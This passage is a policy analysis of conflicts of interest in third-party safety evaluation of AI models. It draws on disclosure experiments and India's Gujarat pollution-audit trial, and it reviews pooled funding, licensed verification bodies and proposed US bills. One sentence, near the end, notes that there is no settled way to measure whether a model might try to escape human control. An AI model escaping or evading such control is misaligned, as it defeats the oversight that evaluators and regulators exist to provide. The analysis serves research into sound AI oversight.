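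AI evaluators have less room to exaggerate than the students did. An adviser in the coin experiment could write down any number without explaining it, whereas an evaluator's benchmark score has to match its logs. The danger is greater for judgements that can't be checked against logs, such as whether a risk is "low" or "very low", or whether a redaction affected the conclusions. An evaluator that has published two pages about its ties to a developer might feel that it has done its duty and can give the developer the benefit of the doubt. The experiments don't show that this happens in AI evaluation, but they are a reason not to treat a long disclosure as a sign of a careful report.

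### Officials and customers

None of these experiments was about AI, and surveys on trust in AI usually cover institutions in general. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, people had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in companies or governments to develop and govern AI in the public interest. That suggests people would trust a test more if it carried a university's name. The survey doesn't show whether they would trust the result less if they learned that the university had used a developer's free credits.

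A direct test would give people the same evaluation report with different statements about who ran and paid for the evaluation, then ask how likely they thought the model was to be safe. Some reports should contain a pass and others a fail, because a sensible reader would discount a conflicted evaluator's pass but not its fail. Readers who discounted both would only be reacting to the word "conflict". The researchers would also need cases in which it later became clear whether the model was safe. Otherwise, they could measure whether disclosure changed people's trust but not whether it improved their judgement.

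A disclosure can be more useful to officials than to most readers, because officials can respond by asking for more evidence. In the earlier example, a pass from the conflicted evaluator left a 62% chance that the model was safe. Suppose a regulator then orders a test by the independent evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to the conflicted evaluator's. The chance rises to 89% if the model passes again and drops to 9% if it fails. The regulator doesn't need to know exactly how biased the first evaluator was to see that a second test is worthwhile.

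Not every official can make a developer hand over evidence. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but when a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, Anthropic refused. In the United States, where testing is voluntary, officials who read about a conflict may, like everyone else, have to guess how much to discount the result.

Even experts cannot reliably guess how far to discount a result because of a conflict of interest. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some of the students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Psychologists call this anchoring,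 and professionals are prone to it too. In an earlier study that Cain cites, changing a house's listing price shifted estate agents' valuations of it, though they were supposed to judge the property on its merits. A minister who sees a score of 94% and then reads about the evaluator's funding may adjust the figure, but probably by too little.

Consumers face the same problem with less information. Most see a headline score in an advertisement, a news story or a leaderboard, usually without the note about who paid for the test. They are also unlikely to commission a second test before choosing a chatbot. They will not see a disclosure in an appendix to a system card, and even if it were printed next to the score, they would still have to work out how much to discount the score.

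Details about how the test was run would be more useful to them than disclosure of the evaluator's conflicts of interest. If they know that a score is the best of ten runs, they can adjust for it, which in the earlier example would mean subtracting about three points. They can't calculate a similar adjustment for a grant the evaluator received from the developer's investors.

Consumers can also benefit from disclosures they never read. A hospital's purchasing department, an insurer or a journalist may read the conflict statement and refuse to rely on the result, and that possibility gives evaluators a reason to behave well towards everyone. John and colleagues add that watchdog groups can use disclosures to look for patterns across many studies, much as *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* did with system cards.

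The strongest argument for disclosure may be that it discourages people from accepting conflicts in the first place. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often chose to avoid it, and their advice improved as a result. This benefit doesn't depend on readers being able to correct for bias, but it does require a conflict that the evaluator can avoid. An evaluator can turn down a developer's shares or postpone talks about a job, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whether or not it discloses this.

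## What reduces a conflict when disclosure does not?

An evaluator that discloses its dependence on a developer is still just as dependent. Reducing the conflict requires changing who chooses the evaluator, pays it, checks its work or decides what it sees. The best evidence that such changes can work comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. The auditor then reported to the factory and to the state regulator. Formal safeguards barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate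 reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. When independent engineers measured dust and soot in the factories' emissions, 59% of their readings were above the legal limit. Only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the limit, and 73% were between 75% and 100% of it.

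These comparisons come from a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system, and the other changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
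- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. Firms that did so reported more violations at the factories under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

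Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at the factories where the regulator was likely to act on them.

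The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the treated factories got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Auditors could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody had checked their readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the re-checks. Copying only one of the changes in AI evaluation may therefore not work as well.

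Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually start colluding. They also warn that other industries may respond differently.

### Assignment and re-checks for AI models

An outside body could assign evaluators to AI models by lottery, but it would have few evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose only eight organisations can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, and five of them have close ties to the developer. Excluding those five would leave three to choose from, and the developer could try to stay on good terms with all three.

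Scarce expertise is a serious limit on random assignment, but it is a weaker objection than it first appears. In Gujarat, the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. This suggests the AI field could keep many of its current evaluators and change the terms they work under. An evaluator that gets its next assignment from a lottery has little to gain by pleasing the developer it is testing now, unless it wants something else from that developer, such as a job.

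Somebody also has to make the developer accept its assigned evaluator. A Gujarat factory that refused an audit risked closure. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, says in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the state regulator took part in the experiment from the start and approved the changes. The European Commission has comparable power over AI developers, but the British and American institutes do not.

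A second team would re-check an AI evaluation by repeating a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and number of attempts. The developer would have to keep a frozen copy of that version, because it might change the model in the meantime. For a longer investigation, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the second team could read the same confidential files and report whether it reached the same conclusions.

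Even occasional re-checks would make it risky for an evaluator to soften findings. If an evaluator softens one finding in every assessment and a second team re-checks one assessment in five at random, the chance that ten assessments in a row escape a re-check is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). The second team would still have to notice the softened finding, which is easier with a benchmark score than with a judgement that a risk is "low".

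Bonuses for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's auditors had a measurable target, the concentration of dust, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second team would reward them for guessing its findings and penalise any evaluator that found a real problem the second team missed. Bonuses make more sense for tests with a clear score, as long as both teams put equal effort into elicitation.

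### Paying through a common fund

AI reformers have copied the Gujarat system's central pool more directly than its other parts. In a July 2025 plan published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

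A shared fund makes evaluators less dependent on any one developer. Suppose five developers each pay in $20 million a year, and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund loses 20% of its income, and all the evaluators it supports share the loss. If that developer had paid its evaluator directly, the evaluator would have lost the whole fee. The protection is weaker when one company supplies most of the money, as could happen if contributions were based on spending.

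The plan also depends at first on companies volunteering. Under it, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring in the founding members and the first money. Companies would then have a lot of influence over the fund's original rules, and they could leave if they disliked the results. Under a later partnership with Accenture, Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on evaluation that it arranges itself, four times the largest contribution in the plan.

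Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies after a set period. This is sensible, but Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and most of its audits were still unreliable, because the next auditor also wanted the factory's money. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal of a protected channel for evaluators to report interference may help more, especially if companies that retaliate face penalties.

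### Independent verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their November 2026 paper discusses independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its main proposal is to divide up the decisions that a developer can now make alone.

| Decision | Usual practice now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
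| Who evaluates | The developer invites or hires someone | An allocation committee picks from licensed bidders |
| Who pays | The developer or the evaluator's donors | A fund that collects compulsory fees from companies |
| What the evaluator sees | The developer decides | The evaluator sets out what it needs, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
| Whether anyone retests | Nobody has to | The fund keeps a reserve for retests that companies cannot veto |
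| What the public reads | Often a report the developer can redact | A standard statement of what was tested, the result and its limits |

Developers could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but they could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the committee would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. The fund would pay in stages as evaluators completed the work, without rewarding them for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

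An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. At present a developer can withhold a file and still hope for a reassuring report. If withholding the file would probably lead to a public finding of "insufficient evidence", the developer has a reason to hand it over.

IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. An evaluation firm that also does consulting, such as Accenture, would therefore have to choose between advising and testing each AI company.

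The scheme needs a licensing authority, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and organisations to certify evaluators and validate their methods, and most of these bodies do not exist yet. All would need experts, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the current pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They suggest training programmes and proficiency tests, some of them hidden in ordinary work, as they are in forensic laboratories. These could widen the pool, but probably not before developers have released many more models. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so the scheme would pay to expand the field they work in.

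Companies could still try to capture the fund. They would have no vote on assignments, and committee members would serve fixed terms and have to withdraw from decisions in which they had a conflict. But those members might come from the same small circle as the evaluators. American drug companies pay similar fees towards the review of new medicines, and they help negotiate that programme's terms every five years. Compulsory payment stops a company from withdrawing its money, but also gives it a reason to lobby over how the fund works.

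A developer can also influence independent evaluators by narrowing the question they must answer. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. An evaluator could apply that standard honestly and still have no reason to report a serious danger just below it.

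States have begun to pass laws on such organisations, mostly without the measures that worked in Gujarat. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but companies do not have to use designated evaluators. Illinois requires annual audits starting in 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of the developers. Developers can presumably still pay their auditors under this rule, so regulators or courts will have to decide how much an auditor can earn from one developer and still count as independent.

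### Matching the evaluator to the test

Some tests need more independence than others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, sets out criteria for deciding who should create a test, which may be a different body from the one that runs it. The first step is to identify which bodies could do the work, given the expertise, money, security clearance and model access it requires. The second is to ask which of them would be quick and independent enough.

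If a capable body has a conflict, the memo's criterion for whether it should write a test is whether, and how soon, a public institution could tell that the test was faulty. A developer that wants its model to do well could still reasonably write a test that others can easily check, but it should not write one whose flaws would show up only after a disaster.

The memo works through three examples:

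| What the test measures | What its creators need | Who should create it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Classified information and extensive access to the model | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people towards such weapons using unclassified information | Biological expertise but little special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers |
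| Whether people can misuse a model for hacking, tested from the outside | Security expertise but little special access | The same |

Using several groups for the second and third tests also guards against one group's blind spots. But if only one organisation can do the work, there is no choice to make in the second step. For some tests of a model's inner workings, that organisation may be the developer.

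Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that government institutes negotiate access on behalf of outside evaluators. This would help because an evaluator with a guaranteed income from a common fund can still fear losing its access. An institute negotiating for ten evaluators would be harder for developers to punish than any one of them. However, the British and American institutes also need developers' goodwill, and a government that controlled access could favour evaluators whose findings suited it. Published rules for choosing evaluators and a right of appeal to someone outside the government would limit such favouritism.

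Once an evaluator has been chosen, readers still need to know how thorough its work was. In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. The lowest resembles the outside tests that developers already arrange, with limited time and access. The highest involves continuous checks strong enough to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors, and could support an international treaty.

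Such levels would stop a developer from using the same word, "audited", for a two-week test and a year of inspections. But they mainly measure how hard it would be for the company to fool the auditor. A friendly auditor with complete access could still interpret what it saw too generously, so a high level is most convincing when someone other than the developer has chosen the auditor. Deep access also raises the risk of leaks because more outsiders would see the company's secrets. The most thorough audits may therefore have to use the fewest people.

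### The bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test the models.

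| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff's bill | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rules on release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

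*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a response to companies that write their own rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. A developer could not end these evaluators' access in response to a bad report, though it can end METR's or Apollo's.

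The draft would also concentrate power in a different way. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whoever sets the rules should not also apply them. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the safety standards and test the models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. A Secretary who wanted to help one company or punish another could pressure the evaluators at several points. An outside review of a random sample of their findings would make such pressure harder to hide. Permanent government evaluators could also grow friendly with the engineers they see every day, so the regulator would need to rotate them between companies.

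In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would have verification organisations do the testing, which would put some distance between the evaluators and politicians. But that distance is useful only if the developer doesn't choose and pay the organisations. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have licensed these organisations to assess large developers twice a year. Licensing can keep out unqualified evaluators, but it does not stop a developer from looking for the most lenient licensed one.

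None of the three bills has been promoted for how it handles evaluators' own conflicts. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on testing, liability and the pace of AI development, but do not mention rules on evaluators' shares, friendships or future jobs. If the SAFE AI Act's evaluators were federal employees, the criminal law that covers CAISI's staff would apply to them too. Private evaluators under the other two bills would need equivalent rules, in the law or as a condition of their licences.

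Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so each developer might release nine models in those 18 months.

The White House's SI Force, which deals with the most advanced AI, has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. A company with less than a month to find an auditor will probably hire one it already knows. If the company also pays that auditor and can replace it next year, the arrangement will have the same basic flaw as Gujarat's old audits.

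### Publishing the evidence

All these remedies try to make the evaluator more trustworthy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes relying less on the evaluator's judgement. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can decide for themselves. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

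Cotra thinks it is too early to talk mainly about "verifying" companies' safety claims. Most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore look at the same company and disagree. Choosing an evaluator with no financial ties removes one source of error, but readers still depend on a difficult scientific judgement.

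She thinks publishing the evidence would have three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists who have less to gain from fast AI progress could take part in setting standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This outside scrutiny would work a little like Gujarat's re-checks, except that evaluators wouldn't know who would check their work, or whether anyone would.

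METR, Cotra's employer, would benefit from greater demand for outside investigations, but it would also have to expose its reasoning to critics. She cites METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in as a good example, though she concedes that METR did not publish its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

METR could not meet the same standard six weeks later, when Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence from its November assessment. Cotra had already accepted that companies' trade secrets would make complete transparency impossible. The more an investigation depends on secrets, the more readers have to trust the people who carried it out, because less of the evidence can be published.

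Kalkar and colleagues offer a partial solution in which different audiences see different amounts of the findings, as in the Canadian guidance. The company and the licensing authority would receive the full findings, and regulators or courts could obtain them when they had to act. A business using the model would see the results relevant to its own use, and the public would get the short statement. This protects secrets better than full publication, but the public would again have to trust officials to read the confidential part properly.

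Even full publication would show readers only the evidence that the evaluator collected. Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. Readers would also have to trust that evaluators had asked for the right files, because a reader can spot a bad inference from a published log but cannot see a warning in a log that the evaluator never requested.
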